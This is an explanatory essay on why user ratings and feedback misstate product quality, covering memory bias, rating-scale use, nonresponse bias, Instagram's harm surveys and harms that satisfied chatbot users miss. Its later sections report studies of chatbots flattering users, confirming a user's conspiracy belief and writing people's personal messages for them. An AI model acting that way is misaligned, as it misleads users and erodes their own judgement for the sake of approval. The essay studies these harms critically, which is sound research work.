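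Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, although the short one would have meant less pain. During both trials they had turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, average discomfort was nearly identical in the two trials (8.44 and 8.34), and it fell by 2.65 points over the last half minute of the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, 5 did. The researchers then repeated the experiment without the dial, in case it had drawn attention to the ending, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

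Most students remembered which trial was longer, but the length had little effect on their choice. They tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a peak-and-end pattern, in which people judge an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last one. In an earlier study, people read series of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes and judged how bad each episode was overall. They rated 2-5-8-4 as much less bad than 2-5-8. The extra five minutes raise the total from 15 to 19 but lower the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6.

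These were small experiments on a simple kind of pain, and the researchers don't claim that people always ignore duration. But if session ratings follow the same pattern, a user who gets fifty minutes of useless answers and then a good one could rate the session higher than a user who gets twenty minutes of decent answers and a dull ending. Training on such ratings would favour ending a bad session pleasantly over ending it sooner.

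Sometimes the end of an experience deserves the extra weight. A programmer who fixes a bug after an hour of struggling has got what she wanted, and her relief is partly a correct judgement that the hour was worth it. The long cold-water trial led to no such result, and none of the students mentioned an advantage that would have justified the extra pain. A video feed is closer to the cold water, since an evening of scrolling usually doesn't lead to a result either.

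The experiment also bears on retention, because choosing which trial to repeat is a lot like choosing which app to reopen. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits are better evidence of welfare than long sessions because people decide deliberately whether to come back. The students also chose deliberately, but deliberation doesn't help much if people misremember the experience.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and doubt that any of them would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They are less sure what to do about such mistakes. Suppose a doctor could improve patients' memories of a procedure by adding a few minutes of milder pain. Few patients would agree to this beforehand, yet most of those who had tried both versions would choose the longer one. A hedonist would go by the pain at each moment and skip the extra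 minutes. The decision is harder for someone who thinks welfare is getting what you want, because the patients with first-hand experience want the longer procedure. The evidence that the students' memories were misleading came from their own moment-by-moment reports on the dial, so the experiment supports changing when people are asked rather than abandoning self-reports.

### One person's four and another's three

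Even accurate judgements can produce misleading numbers if people use rating scales differently. Some people give five stars to anything that works, while others give five only to the best thing they have seen all year. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured such differences with calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people give different ratings to the same described situation, they probably use the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these were related to demographic characteristics.

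The link to demographics matters most when a company compares different populations. Suppose older users give half a point more than younger ones for the same experience. An app with mostly older users will then score higher than an equally good app with mostly younger ones, and it will appear to improve whenever younger users leave. In an A/B test, random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of generous and harsh raters, so their habits largely cancel out unless the change being tested affects how people use the scale.

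Random assignment does not solve another problem. Answers such as "bad", "fine" and "great" are ordered, but they don't show how far apart they are. The table gives invented results for two versions of an app.

| | Bad | Fine | Great | Average if "fine" = 2 | Average if "fine" = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Version B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 2.15 | 2.38 |

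If "bad" counts as 1 and "great" as 3, version B scores higher when "fine" counts as 2, but version A scores higher when "fine" counts as more than 2.2. Both sets of values keep the answers in order, so we can't tell from the survey which is correct.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the problem goes deeper, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. But suppose that true happiness is $e^x$, where $x$ is the quantity that follows the bell curve. This stretches out the top of the scale without changing anyone's rank or anyone's answer, and a group's average becomes

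$$e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

so groups with more spread gain from the change. Take one group with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 1$, and another with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.2$. The first group is happier on the original scale. On the stretched scale its average is about 3.0 and the other group's is about 3.4. If the happier group had the larger spread, stretching out the bottom of the scale enough would reverse the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from both moves only if the spreads are exactly equal, which real groups' spreads almost never are.

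Bond and Lang found that none of nine prominent areas of happiness research met the conditions for ranking groups by happiness without assuming how happiness is distributed. One example is Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment that gave American families in poor neighbourhoods help to move. Whether it made them happier depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. The Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries don't get happier as they get richer, depends on the same assumption.

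Other researchers accept the mathematics but question how much it matters in practice. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, derived a test of whether any relabelling could reverse a given regression result. The equivalent check for the table above is to compare cumulative shares. Version B has more users at "great" but fewer at "fine" or better, so its lead can be reversed. If it had more users on both counts, no relabelling that kept the answers in order could put A ahead. A reversal would then have to depend on differences among people who gave the same answer, and Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals speculative. *The comparability of subjective scales* also argues that there are good reasons to reject the assumptions behind Bond and Lang's reversals.

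Response times are one source of evidence about the hidden distances, since people tend to answer faster when they are far from the border between two options. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, confirmed this effect in an online survey and worked out how to use it to test assumptions such as the bell curve. An app could easily record the same timings.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), the broadest check so far, re-examined results from more than 80 papers in top economics journals. The direction of an effect usually held up if people treated the steps between points on the scale as mildly uneven. Statistical significance and the relative sizes of effects were much less reliable, even when the unevenness was modest. Survey answers are therefore fairly dependable for a company that only wants to know whether a change made users more or less satisfied. Building them into a ranking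 formula is riskier, because the weights depend on how much better one answer is than another.

Companies choose a labelling whenever they turn answers into a metric. YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts videos rated four or five stars, so a fall from three stars to one doesn't change it. In the invented test, a company that counted only "great" answers would launch version B, and one that counted "bad" answers would keep version A. To choose between the versions, a company has to decide whether a great experience for 15 more users in every hundred is worth a bad one for 10 more, and it can't determine that from the survey answers.

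## Who gives feedback, and who never does?

A score includes only the people who answered. On most products they are a small minority of users, and they may have had better or worse experiences than everyone else. Any such difference causes an error called **nonresponse bias**, which a bigger sample doesn't correct.

### How silence changes a score

Let $r$ be the chance that a user answers and $s$ the answer that user would give, counting a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. Someone who is three times as likely to answer has three times as much influence on the score. The score therefore comes out as $E[rs]/E[r]$, where $E$ means the average over all users. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

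$$\text{observed average} = \frac{E[rs]}{E[r]} = E[s] + \frac{\text{Cov}(r,s)}{E[r]}$$

where $E[s]$ is the average if everyone had answered. When answering has nothing to do with satisfaction, the covariance is zero and the score is right on average, even at a 1% reply rate. A low reply rate isn't a problem in itself. If everyone's chance of answering halved, the covariance would halve too and the error would stay the same. The error comes from some people being much more likely to answer than others.

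Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users. It serves 9,000 of them well, and 3% of these users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with 90% of those clicks being thumbs-up. It harms the other 1,000, and 1% of these users click, with 30% of those clicks being thumbs-up.

| | Users | Answers | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 9,000 | 270 | 243 |
| Harmed | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 246 |

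The score is 246 out of 280, or 87.9%. If everyone had answered, it would have been 84%. The formula gives the same gap of 3.9 points when the covariance, 0.00108, is divided by the average chance of answering, 0.028.

The next table shows what happens if the product gets worse and the harmed users then give up on it.

| Situation | Score | If all current users answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 users harmed | 87.9% | 84% |
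| 2,000 of 10,000 users harmed | 85.4% | 78% |
| Those 2,000 leave | 90% | 90% |

When the number of harmed users doubles, the score falls by 2.5 points while the true figure falls by 6. The error grows from 3.9 points to 7.4, so a company couldn't fix the score by subtracting the same bias every month. An A/B test between the first two situations would identify the right version but show less than half the true difference.

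The last row is worse, because the score peaks without anyone being better off. Even a survey that every remaining user answered would show the rise. Retention is a better measure here, because it would show that a fifth of the users had left, at least if the company tracks the same 10,000 people. A count of total users might not show the loss if enough new ones had signed up.

The bias can also lower the score. If anger led 10% of the 1,000 harmed users in the first situation to respond, the score would be 73.8%, about ten points too low. Online ratings of products and services often cluster at five stars, with a smaller cluster at one star, partly because people with strong feelings are more likely to leave a rating. These ratings also tend to be inflated. Where a low rating could cost a driver or host some income, many people give five stars for anything acceptable and use four stars to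 complain.

### How few people click

Companies publish little about how often chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down, or which users do it. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, someone who sends ten messages a day would leave one every hundred days, but probably a few people click often and many never do. Responses to TikTok's surveys seem to be similarly uneven. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict who would answer a survey card, and one of its most important inputs was how many surveys the user had answered before. The same people keep answering, so their tastes strongly influence what the company learns.

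Negative feedback is especially rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis that found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. People may see far more posts they like than posts they dislike, but dislike buttons are also usually harder to find, which Yu and colleagues give as a reason why such signals are scarce. The few negative clicks are still useful. When Facebook used them to predict dislike and changed its ranking accordingly, users rated posts 3.3% higher on "worth your time", and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

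Settings are the clearest example of how little a company can infer from inaction. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were shown by default. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were similar, 65% of people wanted to see the counts enough to change a setting, fewer than 1% wanted to hide them enough to change one, and about 34% would have kept either default. A company that treats keeping the default as a choice would count that third of its users as content with whichever version it gave them.

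Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's user safety work from 2009 to 2015, made a similar complaint in court in August 2026 about an Instagram tool called "Take a Break". Users have to turn it on themselves, and in his experience very few people turn on any given setting. He compared it to an airbag that drivers must switch on every time they drive, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies can get more people to use such settings. One platform at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues held had increased the use of controls as much as tenfold with methods such as prompts and more visible buttons.

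### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed users with its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Slides describing the survey became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Meta's TRIPS survey had concentrated on experiences that broke the company's rules, and BEEF was meant to cover other bad experiences too. It evidently surveyed 238,000 users, though the figure printed in The Record is missing a digit.

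Instagram drew a random sample and asked each person about five issues, picked at random from a list of 22. Of those who responded, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past seven days. The list included bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but also app crashes, trouble posting a picture and too many ads, so the figure doesn't mean that half of users had suffered serious harm. The share who had experienced any of the 22 issues must have been higher, because each person was asked about only five.

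Respondents also reported what they did next. Most often they blocked or muted the account, and next most often they closed Instagram. The company can learn little from either response, because people block friends who post too often as well as strangers who frighten them, and they close the app for many reasons.

Bejar returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021 and used the survey data to show Meta's leaders how little their reporting system picked up. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those people reported it, and 2% of the reports led to the content being taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one report would lead to a removal.

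The 51% appears to be the BEEF figure, so it includes people who were annoyed by ads or crashes and had nothing to report. The reporting rate for harassment alone may well be higher than 1%, but it would have to be many times higher for a count of reports to give a fair picture of it.

His figures for teenagers changed as the research went on. In the first results, 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the past week, which the research team later revised to 13%. Initially, 39.4% of that age group reported feeling worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while the slides give 27.4% for girls and 14.6% for boys. Even the lower figures represent a great many children, but the first estimate nearly halved on revision, which is a good reason to be careful with any single survey result.

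Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition. Claims Journal (2026) reported this from a court filing, which also showed that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. He has a point, since people forget when things happened and interpret words such as "unwanted" differently. But Meta uses survey answers to rank posts, so it evidently thinks self-reports are good enough for some purposes.

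Meta's public reports instead measure the share of all views that contain rule-breaking content. At a trial in New Mexico, Bejar called these statistics misleading. According to Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026), 16.3% of users in an internal survey reported seeing nudity or sexual activity on Instagram in one week, while Meta publicly reported that such content made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views. Meta replied that its policies must be precise so that it can enforce them consistently.

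The two figures are in different units, and both could be true. If a share $p$ of views contains nudity and a person sees $n$ posts in a week, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.025%, this reaches 16.3% at about 710 posts a week, or roughly 100 a day, which is not unusual for someone scrolling a feed. (This assumes that nudity is spread evenly over everyone's views and that users and Meta define it the same way.) So both numbers could be right. But a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to see such content needs the number per person, and the number per view makes the problem sound negligible.

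Bejar made this argument more generally at the states' trial in August 2026, shortly before Meta settled, when he testified that Meta tracked how much content broke its rules but not how much harm its users experienced (Jones 2026, *Former employee says Meta ignored warnings about youth mental health risks*). His Senate testimony suggests that the two can differ widely. During his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported didn't break any rule. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. An ordinary photo of a party can hurt a teenager whose friends deliberately left her out, and a reviewer who sees only the photo can't know that.

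### Why people stay silent

The most important reasons for not giving feedback are those that apply more to people who have been harmed. Effort is the obvious reason, but it wouldn't bias the score if clicking were just a nuisance, and equally annoying for everyone.

One reason people don't give feedback is that the form doesn't fit what happened. When Bejar's daughter was 14, a stranger propositioned her on Instagram. She could block him, but she had no way to report why. Bejar told the Senate that forms often make people misdescribe their experience to fit a category from the company's rules. His team at Facebook had rewritten its reporting tool in words that teenagers helped to choose, asking what was happening, what they felt and how strongly. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started the process finished it. By the end, 82% did, although the process had more steps. The later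 version also covered a wider range of problems, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the increase is hard to explain if effort was the main obstacle.

People also stop reporting when they think nothing will happen, and a 2% success rate gives them good reason to think so. Bejar proposed that companies offer "I don't think reporting this issue will help me" as an answer, which would at least show when people are discouraged.

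Shame is harder to study, because people who are ashamed of something tend not to tell researchers about it either. Talking to a parent or close friend was the second least common response in the BEEF survey, which is consistent with embarrassment but doesn't prove it. Clicking thumbs up or down on a chatbot's reply can also send the company the whole conversation, and someone who has just confided an affair or an eating disorder may not want to draw attention to it.

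Some people have difficulty giving feedback. A user in the middle of a panic attack is unlikely to stop and rate the chatbot's last answer, and a ten-year-old may not understand that the thumbs-down button is for complaints. The age options in the BEEF survey started at 13, so a younger child with an account couldn't have reported their age truthfully. Someone with a tremor could find it difficult to hold a finger on a message to leave a heart. People who use a product in their second language may understand its answers but not the wording of a survey.

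Users who give no feedback may be perfectly happy, so we can learn very little from a score without some assumption about them. In the invented example, 246 of 10,000 users gave a thumbs-up and 9,720 gave no feedback. The true share of happy users could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all the silent users were unhappy, to 99.7%, if they were all happy.

### Asking a fair sample

The simplest remedy is to choose at random whom to ask, as Instagram did for BEEF. This stops people who readily click feedback buttons from dominating the results, and it reaches people who would never look for one. But the people chosen can still decline to answer. Only 67.5% of BEEF's respondents finished the survey, and because the question about age came last, Instagram didn't know how old the rest were. A sample of users also leaves out people who have never used the product.

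A company can partly make up for this by picking 500 of the silent users at random and contacting them repeatedly, or paying them, until nearly all have answered. Their average would usually be within about three points of the average for all silent users, which is easily enough to show whether the ordinary score is badly wrong. Collecting more thumbs ratings wouldn't show this. With 10 million users and the same reply rates, the invented company would have 280,000 ratings and still get 87.9%. The 500 answers would be far too few to compare two versions of a ranking formula, but the company needs them only to judge how much to trust its usual numbers.

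### Correcting for who answered

To correct for nonresponse at TikTok, Yu and colleagues use their model of who answers to estimate each user's chance of submitting the survey, then weight each answer by one divided by that chance. In the invented example, each answer from a well-served user would count about 33 times and each answer from a harmed user 100 times. The 243 and 3 thumbs-up become 8,100 and 300, and the score becomes 84%, which is correct.

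The correction works because the example supplies the correct chances of answering. If the model couldn't distinguish harmed users from well-served ones, it would give everyone the same weight and the score would stay at 87.9%. If harmed users never answered at all, there would be no answers from them to weight. When a few answers represent many people, each one has a large effect on the score. If one of the ten harmed users who answered had pressed the other thumb, the corrected score would change by one percentage point.

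Yu and colleagues tested whether the correction helped their model predict survey answers. They measured how often the model gave a higher chance of dislike to a video the user disliked than to one the user didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The correction raised this score from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer. In A/B tests, the corrected model also reduced the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 3.53%.

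The correction worked less well for reluctant users on a survey about sexual content. In the most reluctant quarter, the model's predicted rate of complaints was 74% below the actual rate before the correction and 46% below it afterwards. The researchers could check predictions only against answers that people had given, so the "reluctant" users in these tests are people who seemed unlikely to answer but did. They may be quite different from people who never answer. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random, which weighting can't correct.

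### Reading dissatisfaction in what users write

A chatbot company can also learn from the messages users send after a bad answer. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect dissatisfaction in those messages without anyone having to click a feedback button. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 147 (17.8%) came straight after such an answer.

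Each method's score was roughly the share of its flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Flagging at random would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, so around two in three of their flags would be wrong. GPT-5.1, asked to classify each message without examples, scored 25.9%.

One of the more successful methods checked for a sudden change from the user's previous message. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then typed only "SHORTER", which means little by itself but suggests irritation after a full request. Including the previous message raised this method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. Other signs, such as repeated requests, were misleading. People repeat a request when the first answer was bad, but also when it was good and they want more of the same.

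The advantage of looking for a change mostly disappeared in other languages. Including the previous message raised the score by less than a point in Polish and lowered it by a point in Japanese. With only 20 Polish and 26 Japanese conversations, the difference may be due to chance or to the simpler set-up the researchers had to use. But a company that developed such a detector in English and applied it everywhere could miss more dissatisfaction among people who write in other languages, which would bring back nonresponse bias in another form.

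These are early results, and better software trained on far more conversations would probably do better. But Saito and colleagues used what users said about their own dissatisfaction as the correct answer, so a detector trained this way still wouldn't learn to find harm that users hadn't noticed. It also needs the user's next message, so it would still miss some of the most dissatisfied people, who give up after a terrible answer without writing again.

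### Following people who leave

Exit surveys usually appear when someone closes an account or cancels a subscription, so they miss the many people who just stop opening the app. People who are fed up with a company also have little reason to fill out its survey.

Satisfaction results are more informative when they include users who left, even if those users don't answer. A company could choose a group of users in January and report on all of them in June, whether or not they still use the product. In the invented example, it would report that of 10,000 people, about 7,200 were satisfied, 800 were dissatisfied and 2,000 had left, instead of reporting only a score of 90%. An A/B test also needs to count the people who leave, because otherwise a version that drives unhappy users away will get a better score than one that keeps them.

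Some of the people who left may have been satisfied. People stop using a job-search app when they find a job, and someone who asked a chatbot for help with a divorce may never need it again. To estimate how many of the 2,000 left for reasons like these, the company would have to contact a random sample of them and try hard to get answers.

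## Which harms leave users satisfied?

Even if every user answered every survey honestly, a company would miss **silent harms**, which are losses that users don't notice or don't trace to the product. Sometimes the user can't check the answer. A patient who asks about her medicine probably doesn't know enough to recognise wrong advice. The harm can also come after the rating, as when a student gives a chatbot five stars for help with his homework and finds out in the exam that he never learned the method. Other users notice the loss but don't connect it to the product. Someone who has gradually become lonely may blame a new job or a move rather than the chatbot that now answers the questions he used to ask his friends.

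Researchers can find harms that leave users satisfied only by comparing satisfaction ratings with another measure, such as what users say later, their exam results, or how a similar group does without the product.

### High ratings for risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, to take moral judgements from Claude rather than from their own values, or to act against those values. In some, people described a conspiracy against them and Claude replied that it was "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude wrote all of someone's romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them.

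Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The classifications are approximate, though more than 95% were within one severity level of a human rater's.

Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 more conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences in how users rate subjects such as relationships and coding can't fully explain it.

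The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made value judgements against their own values. Many in the second group had realised that something was wrong. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Most of those with false beliefs kept believing them, even when they had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

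This contrast suggests that users do rate a chatbot lower for harming them, but only once they know about the harm. The contrast is partly a product of the method, though. The software often identified regrettable actions by the user's expressions of regret, so it was bound to find unhappy users. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote, lost a friend over it and never mentioned it again wouldn't appear in that group, and may have left a thumbs-up.

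A little algebra shows what this does to a score. Suppose that a new style of answer harms a share $h$ of users. Those who haven't noticed by the time they rate it are $g$ percentage points more likely to press thumbs-up than they would otherwise have been, because the answer pleased them. Those who have noticed are $d$ points less likely to. If a share $k$ of the harmed users have noticed, the score changes by

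$$h\,[(1-k)\,g - k\,d]$$

which is positive whenever $k < g/(g+d)$. With the invented values $g = 5$ and $d = 40$, the score rises as long as fewer than 11% of the harmed users notice in time. If the new style harms 10% of users and 5% of those have noticed, the score goes up by about 0.3 points. If the company asks the same people again when half of them have noticed, it goes down by about 1.8 points.

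Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the real user ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a part other than the problematic one. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, so the rated conversations may include more problematic ones than usual.

A conversation can also carry a risk of harm without causing any. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult email to a landlord may be getting exactly what she wants, and the researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. The thumbs-up may therefore be right for many of these conversations. A thumbs-up is much harder to defend when the user has lost money over a conspiracy that Claude wrongly confirmed.

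Severe cases are so rare that even well-informed ratings would barely reflect them. If every user at severe risk of false beliefs switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, a score based on all conversations would fall by less than a tenth of a point.

### Would a preference model object?

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested how one such model would treat answers that took over the user's judgement. They chose 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to draw out these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model identified the bad ones. The preference model then selected its highest-rated answer from sets of different sizes.

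The preference model has more influence when it picks from a larger set of answers. Suppose that 40% of answers are bad and the model picks from a set of four. If it always ranked bad answers last, it would pick one only when all four were bad, which happens $0.4^4 = 2.6\%$ of the time. If it always ranked them first, it would pick one whenever the set contained any, which happens $1 - 0.6^4 = 87\%$ of the time. If its ranking were unrelated to whether answers were bad, it would pick a bad one 40% of the time, however large the set.

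The real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved much like the indifferent one. That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, since users gave risky conversations above-average ratings. But it also means a chatbot trained only on this model's scores would probably not learn to avoid bad answers. The result is rough because the prompts weren't typical of real use and the model that identified bad answers was inconsistent.

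### Agreement that passes for good advice

Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare two answers to the same user, so their data can't show that people prefer a harmful answer to a better one. Experiments on **sycophancy**, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can test this more directly.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that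 either supported the poster or agreed with the forum.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, which varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. That version gave the increase in quality ratings as 9–15%. The table shows how people who received sycophantic answers differed from those who received critical ones.

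| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic answers. People often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", so they seem to have taken its support as an independent opinion. If the conflict later ended a friendship, both friends would be worse off, but the user would have little reason to blame the chatbot.

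The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical answers making people more apologetic, which might not always be good. Forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some of the people who didn't want to apologise may have been right. The experiments also measured intentions straight afterwards, and people don't always do what they intend.

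The quality ratings are somewhat informative despite these problems. In the live chats, the researchers decided which side each model would take before anyone described a conflict, so neither model's verdict depended on what had happened. People still gave higher ratings to the answers from the model that took their side.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the chatbot flattered them and gave more arguments for their side. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't make people like it more.

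The findings about behaviour are compatible because Schwardmann looked at whether advice pushed people further towards what they already favoured, while Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of advice. A flattering chatbot can mention something the user hadn't considered and still be less useful than a franker one. The findings about preference conflict, perhaps because people want agreement most when they are defending something they have already done, as everyone in the live chats was.

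### Exams and medical answers

An exam is a better check on whether a satisfied user has been harmed than a statement of intentions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised maths with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Students with the standard chatbot did 48% better than the book group in practice, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without AI.

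Those students didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as the book group's, but its users believed they had done better in the exam. Students in both chatbot groups could reasonably have given a thumbs-up during practice, since the chatbot had helped with the problem in front of them, but the company couldn't have used those ratings to judge what they were learning.

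Medical answers are an even clearer case of advice that users can't check. Shekar and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by AI. People couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They trusted AI answers that doctors had rated as inaccurate about as much as those written by doctors, and said they would be willing to follow the inaccurate answers. The experiment shows that patients' trust is a poor test of accuracy, and that clinicians need to check a sample of the answers themselves. It doesn't show how often bad answers injure people, because nobody in it acted on one.

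### Loneliness and what causes it

People usually know when they are lonely, but find it much harder to know why. This is also difficult for researchers, because a survey would show the same link between loneliness and chatbot use whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people turned to chatbots.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned whether people used text or voice and what kinds of conversation they had. The people who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no group that went without AI, and that 28 days may be too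 short for well-being to change measurably.

The evidence on chatbots designed for companionship is also mostly correlational. Stanford researchers surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and found that those who used it mainly for companionship tended to report lower well-being (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people.

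Surveying the same people more than once is better than surveying them once, because researchers can account for how they were doing at the start. It still can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that both makes someone unhappy and leads them to use a chatbot. In this study, 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who they were. The study included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, so its results don't depend only on people who kept using them.

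*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning some to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. The longer break had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being.

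Of these users, 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than companionship. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. This suggests how a useful product could make someone lonelier without their noticing. Each answer saves the user from bothering a colleague, so the user has good reason to rate it highly, but over a year the small conversations it replaces may have been worth something.

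The effect is small and uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations based on the reported result. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. The researchers had the other group stop for a day partly to reduce this problem. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how long they used it each day, so a simple limit on daily use might not help.

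### Studies that found benefits or no harm

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no different from the control group's.

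A company that counted followed advice as a success would have reported a very good result, even though the conversations did people no more measurable good than chatting about hobbies. A survey right after the session would have been misleadingly negative, because discussing problems temporarily lowered well-being, and the advice looked better when people were asked later. The trial can't show what happens when advice is bad, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 people. It also tested a single conversation, not months of them.

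Some chatbots built to improve well-being appear to help. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot were less distressed a month later than a control group. Their scores on a breakup distress scale had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. Most of the improvement would have happened anyway, so users who credited the chatbot with their whole recovery would overestimate its effect almost fourfold. People can fail to identify the real cause of a recovery, as they can with a harm.

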